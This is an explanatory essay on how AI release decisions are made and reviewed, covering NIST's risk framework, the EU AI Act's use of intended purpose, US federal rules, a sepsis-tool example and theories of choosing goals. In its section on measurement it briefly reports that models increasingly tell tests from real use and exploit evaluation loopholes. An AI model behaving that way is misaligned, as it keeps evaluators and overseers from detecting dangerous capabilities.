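# Deciding which AI capabilities and uses are worth their risks, and revising the decision when goals change

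## What is decided before an AI system is released, and by whom

A release decision is a judgement that the expected benefits of an AI system justify the harm it may cause. The companies that build AI systems make such decisions, and so do the organisations that adopt them for their own work. Governments sometimes decide directly and sometimes set conditions for others. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long had standards for this kind of judgement, but those standards fit AI imperfectly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk-management standards for AI itself predate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and so have no single purpose to test them against.

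### Capability, goal and use

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, whether or not anyone wants it done. A deployment goal is what someone wants to achieve with the system. For example, a software company might pay for access to a model that finds flaws so that it can repair its own product before criminals attack it. The actual use is whatever task someone gives the model. An employee of that company might point the model at a competitor's servers, and so might an intruder who had obtained the employee's password.

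The model does much the same work in all these cases. It reads code, reports that a certain input makes the program misbehave, and perhaps supplies a working demonstration. The defender needs the demonstration to check that the repair works, and the attacker needs it to break in. A laboratory test of the model therefore measures the capability but not who will use it. The company can write down its deployment goal in advance, but the actual use becomes known only afterwards, if anyone checks.

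The attacker in this example is realistic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts in over 30 countries, cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools to help with cyberattacks. The companies are reporting on their own products, so the analyses are better evidence that such use happens than of how common it is.

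Most frameworks, including the EU AI Act, start their assessment from the use that a provider intends. Ziosi and colleagues argue that an assessor must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Such a list is short and obvious for the flaw-finding model, but it could be extended indefinitely for a general-purpose model.

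### The points at which someone says yes or no

Releasing an AI system involves a series of decisions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices published the week before the first AI Safety Summit, covers several stages at which a developer can decide whether to continue. The sequence below adds limited outside access as a separate stage.

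1. Training. The developer decides whether to start a training run and whether to continue it. It can stop the run and delete the result. It cannot undo a theft: whoever copies the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, has the model.
2. Internal use. The developer's own staff begin to work with the model. The developer can withdraw it at once, though it may not be able to reverse what the model has already done on the company's systems.
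3. Limited access. A chosen group outside the company gets the model, the course that OpenAI took with the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The developer knows who these users are and can close their accounts. Any code or advice they have obtained stays with them.
4. General access. Anyone may use the model through a website or an API, an interface through which other companies' software calls it. The developer still holds the weights, so it can add filters, remove functions or shut the service down. By now, however, customers have built products on the model, and a shutdown hurts them.
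5. Open weights. Anyone can download the model and run it. The developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards (the filters, limits and monitoring that lower the chance or size of harm) or train new abilities into it.

The UK government also counts giving a model new tools or access, such as an internet connection, as a stage, and suggests a new risk assessment when this happens. It can happen at any time after training. For example, a model that finds flaws in code users paste in poses different risks once it is connected to live servers, even if its weights have not changed.

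Its general advice is to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that developers notice harm while they can still limit it. Some models, however, may be dangerous even to possess, because the developer may be unable to prevent theft of the weights. For those models, the most important decision comes early, and strong security has to be in place before even the staff use them. Reversing a deployment may also be disruptive, so the UK government recommends that developers warn customers in advance that access may be reduced and plan ways to limit the disruption. It takes no absolute position on open weights, since the benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, may in some cases outweigh the risk of a release that nobody can take back.

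### Who decides

The developer makes nearly all the early decisions. Nobody else can stop a training run from day to day, and few outsiders know it is happening. Some developers commit in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks of this general kind in 2025.

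The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides whether to use it for a particular job. A bank that adopts the flaw-finding model chooses which of its systems the model may examine, who operates it and what happens to the findings.

Regulators have had a smaller part so far. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required. Under the UK menu, a developer would inform the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment once safeguards are in place, but would not need their permission.

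NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says everyone involved is jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a given purpose. But when responsibility is shared, each party can assume another has done the checking. This is fairly simple to fix within a single organisation. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the UK government suggests that the board sign off the policy and that named individuals answer for key decisions.

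The problem is harder between organisations, because the developer has not seen the bank's network and the bank has not seen how the model behaved in the developer's tests. The UK government says developers should require deployers to run their own evaluations in their own setting, and should give them the information they need to do so.

### From purpose to decision: the NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Of its four functions, Govern covers standing arrangements, such as who is accountable and how much risk the organisation tolerates, while Map, Measure and Manage lead up to a decision. The items below come from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Suppose the bank is working through them.

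Under Map, the bank records its purpose for the flaw-finding model (finding weaknesses in its payment software before outsiders do), who will operate the model, which laws apply, what it is assuming and how much risk it will tolerate. It sets out the expected benefits and costs, including non-monetary costs, and compares them with a suitable benchmark, perhaps the human testers it already employs. It estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, from sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the project. NIST expects this to be enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system, so a project can end before anyone has run a test.

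Under Measure, the bank tests the system in conditions like those in which it will run, starting with the most significant risks. It must also document which risks it cannot measure. People from inside or outside the organisation who did not build the system take part in the assessment. The central requirement is that the bank demonstrate that the system can fail safely and that its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, does not exceed the tolerance the bank set.

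Release debates also concern marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a stated baseline, such as the risk from models already available. If a free tool already finds the same flaws, releasing another may add little marginal risk even if the residual risk is large.

In Manage, the organisation first determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives, and whether development or deployment should proceed. These are separate questions. The model might meet its aim by finding plenty of flaws but also leak the bank's source code, which would count against going ahead. It might be harmless but find nothing, in which case there is no benefit to set against even a slight risk. NIST's *Manage*, the playbook entry for this step, adds that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and describes formally weighing negative risks against benefits as standard practice.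 The bank can reduce, transfer (through insurance, for example), avoid or accept each serious risk. It must also document the residual risk that it passes on to others, and make someone responsible for switching the system off if its results stop matching its intended use.

NIST's framework gives no figure for tolerable risk and no rule for weighing benefits against harms. NIST deliberately leaves risk tolerance to each organisation and states that the framework's actions are not a checklist. Two banks with identical evidence could therefore follow the framework correctly and reach opposite decisions, so having followed it is weak evidence that a release was wise. The framework is more useful for the written record it calls for, because a reviewer checking a year later whether the system has drifted from its purpose needs a statement of that purpose from before the release.

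Measuring is also the step under the most strain. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. NIST is revising the framework, and in August 2026 it released a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, for comment. Better methods should help, but part of the difficulty does not come from test design.

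### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described that difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but so much other technology depends on the car that changing it means changing much else.

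Collingridge held that the usual method of rational choice, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, fails for a new technology because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage before they fix it. He also advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice.

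Croy reasonably objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge thought that kind of foresight was impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme for monitoring car exhaust. Croy also thinks that an urgent goal can justify a less flexible path. In his view, prediction is possible to varying degrees, and developers should pursue some options that are easy to correct but need not require this of every option.

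The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that many risks are effectively controlled. Control worked where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with air pollutants. It also worked in nuclear power and civil aviation, where a fairly small number of competent operators could build precautions into equipment and routines. The hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined.

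General-purpose AI looks like a hard case by that description. However, as with the nuclear plant, a single organisation can still change a model or turn it off, unless the model's weights have been released openly.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. The second risk is a useful addition to Collingridge's argument, because rules can become as hard to change as the technology they govern.

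Because of the dilemma, a developer or deployer has to decide before release, with incomplete knowledge. A developer that released a system without first judging whether it was worth the risks would learn a good deal, but only after customers had come to depend on the product or others had copied it. If it relied on its forecast and never reviewed the decision, it would miss whatever the forecast had left out. The UK government observes that developers often discover what a system can and cannot do only after millions of people have used it.

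Internal use and limited access are therefore attractive, because they produce evidence while the system is still easy to withdraw. But that evidence is partial. A trial of the flaw-finding model with selected security teams will teach the developer a lot about defenders but little about attackers, because the trial deliberately excludes them.

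## Stating what a system is for

Trial results can count for or against releasing a system only if someone has written down what the system is meant to achieve. NIST recommends such a record but leaves the wording to each organisation. Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the wording also largely determines which rules a system must meet.

### How the EU AI Act uses a stated purpose

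The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, describes a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider's manual, technical documentation, sales materials and public statements all help define this purpose, so a claim in a brochure can widen it as much as a line in the manual.

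Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a system outside its intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. For example, a provider that sells a diagnostic tool for adults could predict that a hurried nurse might rely on it for a child. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under the Act nobody can assess how well a system performs until its provider has stated that purpose.

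EU legislators sorted AI systems into four categories. They banned a few practices, set detailed rules for high-risk systems, required disclosure for a third group that includes chatbots, and left the rest almost unregulated. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market.

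A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU rules on goods such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. For the listed uses, the only test is whether the system's intended purpose includes one of them, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system sold for rating the creditworthiness of companies is therefore outside the category, while one sold for rating individuals is in it, even if the software is much the same. Having a person make the final decision does not change the category, because the system's purpose stays the same.

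These duties do not apply yet. Legislators first set them to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026 they moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* now shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking conformity, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the original timetable, the European Commission explains, systems already on the market before August 2026 came under the duties only if their design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still gives that date after the amendment.

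### The US rule for federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. Its rule applies to US federal agencies that use AI, rather than to the companies that sell it. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

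Before starting such a use, the agency must complete an impact assessment. The assessment must state the intended purpose and expected benefit, and support the benefit with specific metrics or a qualitative analysis. It also covers data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and an independent reviewer's findings. An official must accept the remaining risk.

OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt these and several other minimum practices. An agency must stop a high-impact use that does not meet them unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver, for example because compliance would obstruct critical operations. Agencies must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly.

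The weakness is that the agency writes the assessment, picks the reviewer and grants the waivers. However, the requirement to state a benefit is valuable, and the EU definition of intended purpose has no equivalent. Under that definition, a provider could show that its system does what the manual describes without anyone asking whether the system is worth using.

### A purpose statement for a sepsis tool

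Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Delayed treatment can be fatal, and the early signs are easy to mistake for something milder. Suppose a provider offers a hospital a tool that reads the electronic records of emergency department patients and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis.

The provider might describe the tool like this: "The system uses artificial intelligence to help clinicians improve outcomes for hospital patients." This statement is so broad that it is of little use to a reviewer. It does not mention sepsis, so the tool could miss every case of sepsis without contradicting it. It covers children, surgical patients and decisions about whom to send home, so no use in a hospital would count as misuse. If the hospital later used the tool to plan staffing, a reviewer comparing that use with the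 original statement would find no change.

A more cautious provider might write, "The system calculates a score from heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and white blood cell count, and displays it when it exceeds 60." This is precise but too narrow. It omits the patient group, the user and the action that should follow. A reviewer could check only the arithmetic and the display, so the tool would pass even if the score had nothing to do with sepsis. Lowering the threshold to 58 would contradict the statement, even though the tool's purpose would be the same.

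A usable statement of purpose might read: "The tool warns the responsible nurse and doctor when an adult in the emergency department who is not yet being treated for sepsis is likely to develop it within six hours. The aim is for a clinician to examine the patient within 30 minutes and for treatment to start earlier than it does now. The tool relies on vital signs recorded in the past two hours. It is not for children or pregnant patients, for ranking patients for intensive-care beds, or for ruling out sepsis."

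The figures are only illustrative, but each part of the statement gives a reviewer something to test:

- Accuracy. The reviewer can run the tool on past records and count how many cases it caught in time and how many warnings were false. The words "not yet receiving treatment" matter here. A tool that reacts to a doctor's order for antibiotics would look accurate while telling the doctor nothing new.
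- Response. If staff receive so many false warnings that they stop looking, the tool misses the 30-minute aim even though its accuracy is unchanged.
- Benefit. The hospital can compare how quickly treatment starts with and without the tool. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead if it also hired more nurses that month.
- Conditions. On a busy night staff may record vital signs every four hours, in which case the tool is running outside the conditions its provider described.
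- Exclusions. Usage logs would show warnings about children. They would not show a nurse who relaxed because no warning had appeared, so the reviewer would have to go through the cases the tool missed and ask what staff did.

The last of these is a typical foreseeable misuse, which providers can reduce through training or display design only if they have thought of it first. The statement does not settle how many missed cases the hospital will tolerate.

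The parts of the usable version resemble a list in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026). The list covers the context and conditions of use, the target population, limits on deployment, explicit exclusions and what the system depends on in its surroundings. Ferrario wrote it for auditors who must decide whether two systems are legally the same.

### When a model has no single purpose

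The purpose of a general-purpose model is harder to state. A bank that uses one to find flaws in its payment software can write a statement like the hospital's, but the model's developer cannot, because other customers use the same model to draft letters, translate contracts and do homework. Several kinds of document partly take the place of a statement of purpose.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A reviewer can check whether the model refuses forbidden requests and whether the provider catches customers who break the rules. But the policy doesn't state what the model is for, so the reviewer has no benefit to measure. A provider's product pages are more helpful because they list uses that a reviewer can test, though customers will use the model in many other ways.

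A system's purpose could also be stated in its system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that a developer or deployer gives a model and that take priority over what users type. Both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US executive order on AI in the federal government treat system prompts as something officials can inspect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 research papers, finds contradictory claims about whether such instructions work, and warns of a "false sense of control". Some of the studies report that explicit rules make unsafe answers less frequent, while others find that some models remain unsafe for certain uses despite clear instructions.

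That is a good reason not to treat a system prompt as a safeguard, but a weaker objection to using one as evidence of purpose. If a hospital's "general assistant" has a hidden instruction to rank patients by urgency, the instruction is evidence of what the hospital wanted, even if the model doesn't follow it reliably. The practical obstacle is access. Neumann and colleagues report that most model providers keep their system prompts confidential.

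The deployer's own statement is the most useful substitute, because the deployer knows the job, the users and the people affected. It also carries legal weight. The European Commission explains that, under the Act, an organisation can become responsible for the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk.

### Identity and stated function

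Under the Act, a high-risk system whose intended purpose changes also counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Ferrario argues that the Act therefore contains a theory of identity, though its drafters did not present it as one.

Ferrario draws on a theory by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that an artefact's function and the setting in which people judge whether it works properly make it what it is. He characterises an AI system by its technical function, its documented commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanation and so on) and how well it currently meets them. It remains the same system over time only while all three stay the same. Two systems are identical at a given moment if they match on all three.

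Ferrario imagines a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An epidemic changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians think they are using a different system. Ferrario agrees with the clinicians unless the provider had planned for the changes, because the commitments are different even though the purpose is the same. He argues that a system's identity depends on both its stated function and the standards for performing it.

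Ferrario's other case concerns two facial-recognition systems that one vendor offers to airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs far more. The authorities consider them the same product because passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. In Ferrario's view, whether they are the same product depends on whether speed is among the documented commitments. A purchaser with a detailed purpose statement could have settled this before the tender.

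The condition on performance levels is the least convincing part. Taken literally, it implies that a one-point fall in accuracy produces a new system. Ferrario avoids this by grouping performance into broad bands, so that only a move between bands matters. But somebody has to decide how much accuracy may compensate for unfairness within a band, and he accepts that these weights depend on the designer. He would have providers declare and justify the weights, which at least lets auditors see the choice. He offers the scheme as a conceptual aid and has not tested it in a real assessment.

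The theory is even harder to apply to general-purpose systems. Ferrario asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose is, and suggests it could be answering questions, automating work or providing comfort on a bad day. Its technical function, generating text from prompts, is the same whether it acts as a therapist or reviews scientific papers, so if its stated purpose were only that function, switching between these roles would not count as a change. Ferrario accepts that the technical function is not enough for such systems, and recommends that providers also document the systems' practical uses and social roles and list the uses they do not intend.

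### Can a provider draft its way out?

The provider writes the system's purpose and makes the first judgement about its risk category, under the supervision of national authorities. High-risk status is expensive, so providers have a motive to word the purpose in a way that avoids it. Ferrario expects vague requirements to encourage some organisations to choose their wording in the same way to escape reassessment.

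The crudest way to limit a system's purpose is a disclaimer in the terms of service, but the European Commission would not accept one that excludes high-risk uses if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it, the Commission would treat its purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones. This reading is demanding because the Act's definitions classify foreseeable use outside a system's purpose as misuse. The two are consistent only if foreseeability counts against providers that have not set clear limits. Providers may well contest that in court.

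The provider of the sepsis tool could sell it as a bed-planning aid to avoid the high-risk category. Emergency triage tools are high-risk, but the European Commission gives software that estimates healing time for bed management as an example that falls outside the listed emergency uses. If the brochure advertises earlier treatment, the bed-planning label will not keep the tool out of the high-risk category. If every document consistently describes bed planning, the provider has a much stronger case, even if nurses use the score to decide whom to see first.

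Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules should not work either, since the European Commission assesses connected components as a whole. Listed uses are exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile individuals. A system that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside the category, unless it uses the keywords to help classify the emergency's severity. A screen that shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm they are is exempt as long as it does not evaluate them. The sepsis tool could also qualify if it only tabulated vital signs, but then it would no longer warn anyone. In such cases a provider has to give up the function to avoid the category, which is roughly what the legislators wanted.

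Product law offers a further check, because a component can count as safety-related if its failure would endanger people, whatever its provider intended. A May 2026 draft from the European Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety purpose, but a malfunction could start a fire or release carbon monoxide. The draft uses the Act's original definition of a safety component, which the European Union amended two months later because it risked making too many systems high-risk. The EU explained that a safety function is a purpose the provider determines, which gives the provider's wording more influence over the purpose part of the test. The explanation does not mention abandoning the failure part.

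The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

Even if the European Commission's reading prevails, a provider can stay out of the category by excluding a use clearly and consistently, and the responsibility may pass to its customers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot for filtering job applications. If an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could acquire the duties without realising it.

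## Whether to rank goals before looking at the means

A purpose statement records a goal that somebody has already chosen, and it could read the same however they chose it. The hospital with the sepsis tool may have started from its death rate and looked for a remedy, or it may have seen a demonstration of the tool and then written a goal to suit it. In the second case, it may never have compared the tool with anything else.

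Some writers on decision-making hold that people should settle what they want before considering how to get it. Others reply that nobody can do this, or that anyone who did would choose badly, because the worth of a goal depends partly on what people must give up to reach it. The dispute is older than AI, and most of the examples come from public policy and everyday life.

### Keeney: values first

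The American decision analyst Ralph Keeney makes the case for starting with goals in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*. Most people, he says, treat a decision as a problem that circumstances have forced on them. They list the available alternatives and only then think about how to judge them. Keeney calls this alternative-focused thinking and considers it backward. His argument runs roughly as follows:

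1. Alternatives matter only as means to something the decision-maker values.
2. Values are therefore more fundamental than alternatives, and should guide the rest of the decision.
3. People who start from the alternatives in front of them tend to miss both better alternatives and some of their own objectives.
4. People who start from values can invent new alternatives, and can find decisions worth making that nobody had put to them.

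His example is air pollution. People who draw up alternative standards usually compare them in parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected what mattered to them, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

In the Telfer School of Management's *Improving Your Decision-Making*, the decision-maker first states the decision, writes down the values at stake as objectives, and creates alternatives that serve them. The decision-maker then describes the consequences of each alternative and weighs the pros and cons. A hospital following these steps would frame its decision as "how to reduce deaths from sepsis" instead of "whether to buy this tool". Its alternatives would include more nurses, faster laboratory tests and hourly checks of vital signs.

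Keeney accepts that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful, so his position is milder than the slogan "values first". A strict version would be to rank goals by worth, take the top one and then look for the best way to achieve it. I doubt that many theorists would defend this, but an organisation can easily end up doing it when its board adopts a list of priorities and tells staff to find an AI project for the first one.

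The evidence for Keeney's approach is mixed. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Nutt's research showing that organisations decide better when they use a wider set of criteria, and that firms often use too few. This supports thinking harder about objectives, but a firm could widen its criteria even after seeing the options. In their own experiments, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of unprompted.

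Given that result, people seem to be better at recognising their goals than at listing them. Keeney can take this as a reason to spend more time on objectives, but it is also the strongest objection to ranking goals first, because a ranking made at the start would have left out nearly half of them.

### Lindblom: choosing goals by choosing policies

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought the goal-first method was impossible for most public decisions. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. Under this method, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings. The official would then work out how much of each value equals a given amount of every other, and compare all possible policies, including the abolition of markets. Alternatively,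 the official could aim to keep prices level, consider a few other goals and ignore the rest.

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, defends the second course with three premises. The first is that the human mind is limited, so no person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full ranking of goals requires. The US federal budget then ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings filled many thousands more. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but the parts affect one another and each subcommittee develops its own goals.

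His second premise is that officials have no agreed list of goals. Voters choose between candidates who differ on many issues at once, and most budget questions never come up in a campaign. People do not even agree on which things are goals. One voter wants a tax cut for its own sake, while another wants it as a way to reach full employment.

The third premise is that people learn how much they value things by comparing actual options. Most people cannot say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but they can choose between two policies that offer different amounts of each. Lindblom compares them to a car buyer who may never have thought about a car's looks until choosing between two models.

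He concludes that officials should compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and treat each choice as one in a series. When they choose a policy they also choose among their values, and they should expect experience to change those values. This approach also makes agreement easier, because legislators can agree on a sales tax for quite different reasons. As the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* summarises it, the test of a good policy is typically that analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose.

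That test causes trouble when an organisation adopts an AI system. Suppose the hospital's board votes unanimously for the sepsis tool. The finance director wants shorter stays, the medical director wants fewer deaths, and a third member wants to keep up with a rival hospital. A year later, a reviewer could not judge whether the tool had succeeded, because the board never agreed on what success meant.

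The most serious objection to Lindblom's method is that it neglects important consequences. He admits this, but replies that policy as a whole can still be rational if others attend to those consequences. In his example, a president proposes a highway programme for defence, trade and less congestion. When the plan reaches Congress, state representatives and toll-road authorities defend their own interests. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for a remedy, without needing to trace the problem back to the highways.

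This reply works only if somebody notices the harm and can act on it in time. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never learn that the tool was involved, so there may be nobody to act as the toll-road authority did. And if a developer has released a dangerous model with open weights, a remedy ten years later is of little use.

Lindblom's criticism has held up better than his alternative. In *Incrementalism*, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor finds that the evidence for limited minds and conflicting preferences has grown stronger since 1959. Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its separate rules of thumb are widely used in many applied fields, often combined with the optimising techniques he opposed.

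### Dewey: revising the end on the way to it

Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* places Lindblom close to the American pragmatist philosophers, who held that people can define their purposes only in a concrete situation. John Dewey (1859–1952) is the most important of them for this question. Lindblom's argument rests largely on human limitations and might not apply to a cleverer official, while Dewey's would apply to anyone.

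According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought of a value judgement as a prediction that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that people will value them. Experience can therefore confirm or refute it. He also thought that nobody fully understands an end until they know the course of action that leads to it, because in choosing the end they also choose the drawbacks of the means and the consequences of achieving it. On this view, it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before examining both.

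He gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She looks for a way across and finds a log, but it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor and a fall would injure her badly. She may also notice a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Once she knows what getting there involves, she no longer wants to go, so it would be odd to say that her goal is as good as ever and she only lacks the means.

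Dewey's second example concerns how much weight people give to different qualities. A man who normally prefers cheap, durable suits needs one for a job interview. He might give more weight to style because he has to impress an employer, or he might decide that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit once. He can't settle this from his old priorities, because he formed them for other occasions.

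The standard objection is that this covers only the value of means. Judging means requires some end, judging that end requires a further one, and the chain must stop at something valuable in itself. Dewey replies that people hold some things dear without question during any particular decision, as the woman does with her own safety, but can question them on another occasion. I think this answers the objection, because a decision only needs something to stay fixed while it is being made.

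A harder problem for Dewey is that the woman at the ditch bears the consequences of her own choice, while a hospital that tries out a tool learns from consequences that fall mainly on patients. Dewey also believed that judging and using things changes what people value, which weakens the evidence from a trial. After two years with the sepsis tool, managers might care a great deal about how fast staff respond to warnings, largely because the tool makes this easy to count. Their satisfaction would then show very little about whether the tool serves the hospital's original aim. Dewey does tell people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, so managers who looked only at their own figures would not be following his method.

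### Richardson: making an end more specific

If people may revise their ends, it matters what separates a sensible revision from a mere change of mind. The philosopher Henry Richardson offers an answer in his 1994 book on practical reasoning. He starts from the observation, in *Specifying ends*, that people's initial ends are not absolute, meaning that they need not apply strictly to every possible act (Richardson, 1994). For example, "improve outcomes for patients" leaves open which patients a hospital should help, by when, and how much others may have to give up.

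We can therefore reason about an end by making it more specific, adding who, when, where and by what means. Richardson calls this specification. It differs from applying a rule, since the original end does not logically imply the more detailed one. It also differs from looking for a means, because a hospital that moves from "improve outcomes" to "examine adults with likely sepsis within 30 minutes" has stated its end more exactly. In doing so, it may discover that it wants something slightly different from what it first thought.

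The nineteenth-century philosophers John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that a rational choice between conflicting ends needs a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* defines two options as commensurable if, before choosing between them, a person can adequately represent everything that bears on the choice along a single dimension of value. Sidgwick argued for a common measure on the ground that only a third principle, more general and more certain than either of the others, could rationally settle a conflict between two principles.

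Richardson denies that general principles have to be more certain than concrete judgements. He argues that some of people's firmest judgements are concrete, as Garver reports in a review of Richardson's book (both are titled *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*). The hospital's doctors are surer that they should not leave a septic patient untreated than they are of any formula for total welfare. So they can test a revised end by how well it fits with everything else they hold firmly, and then adjust either the end or their other judgements.

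Garver finds the case convincing but thinks Richardson neglects the practical reasons people have for refusing to reason about ends. If an aim rests on argument, a better or merely cleverer argument can overturn it, so some people will prefer not to open it to argument at all. A hospital that has promised never to rank patients by ability to pay might well want to protect that promise in this way.

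The most important objection for AI is that specification can serve as an excuse. An organisation could narrow almost any aim until its favourite tool satisfies it. "Treat sepsis earlier" might become "respond promptly to the tool's warnings", which a hospital could do perfectly without treating anyone earlier. Richardson's requirement that the new aim fit the agent's other commitments offers some protection, because the doctors also want patients to survive, but a purchasing committee might not include the doctors. One rough check is to ask whether someone who held the original aim, and had never heard of the tool, would accept the new one as what they meant.

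### Three goals in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much the order of work can change the result. A hospital has three goals, which it values on one scale: catching a rare cancer early (A, worth 10), reducing deaths from sepsis (B, worth 7), and cutting the time doctors spend writing discharge letters (C, worth 4). An AI system could help with each. The net value of a route to a goal is the goal's worth multiplied by the chance of achieving it, minus the expected harm on the same scale.

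| Goal | Worth | Route | Chance of success | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catch the cancer early | 10 | AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: fewer sepsis deaths | 7 | AI | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| C: less time on letters | 4 | AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| B: fewer sepsis deaths | 7 | Hourly checks by nurses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

If the hospital followed the strict goal-first rule, it would choose the cancer goal, use AI for it and gain 0.5. Ranking the three AI projects by net value would reverse the order, putting the discharge letters first with 3.4, sepsis second with 1.2 and cancer last. The simplest argument for joint ranking is that the most valuable goal is a poor choice if nothing available is likely to achieve it.

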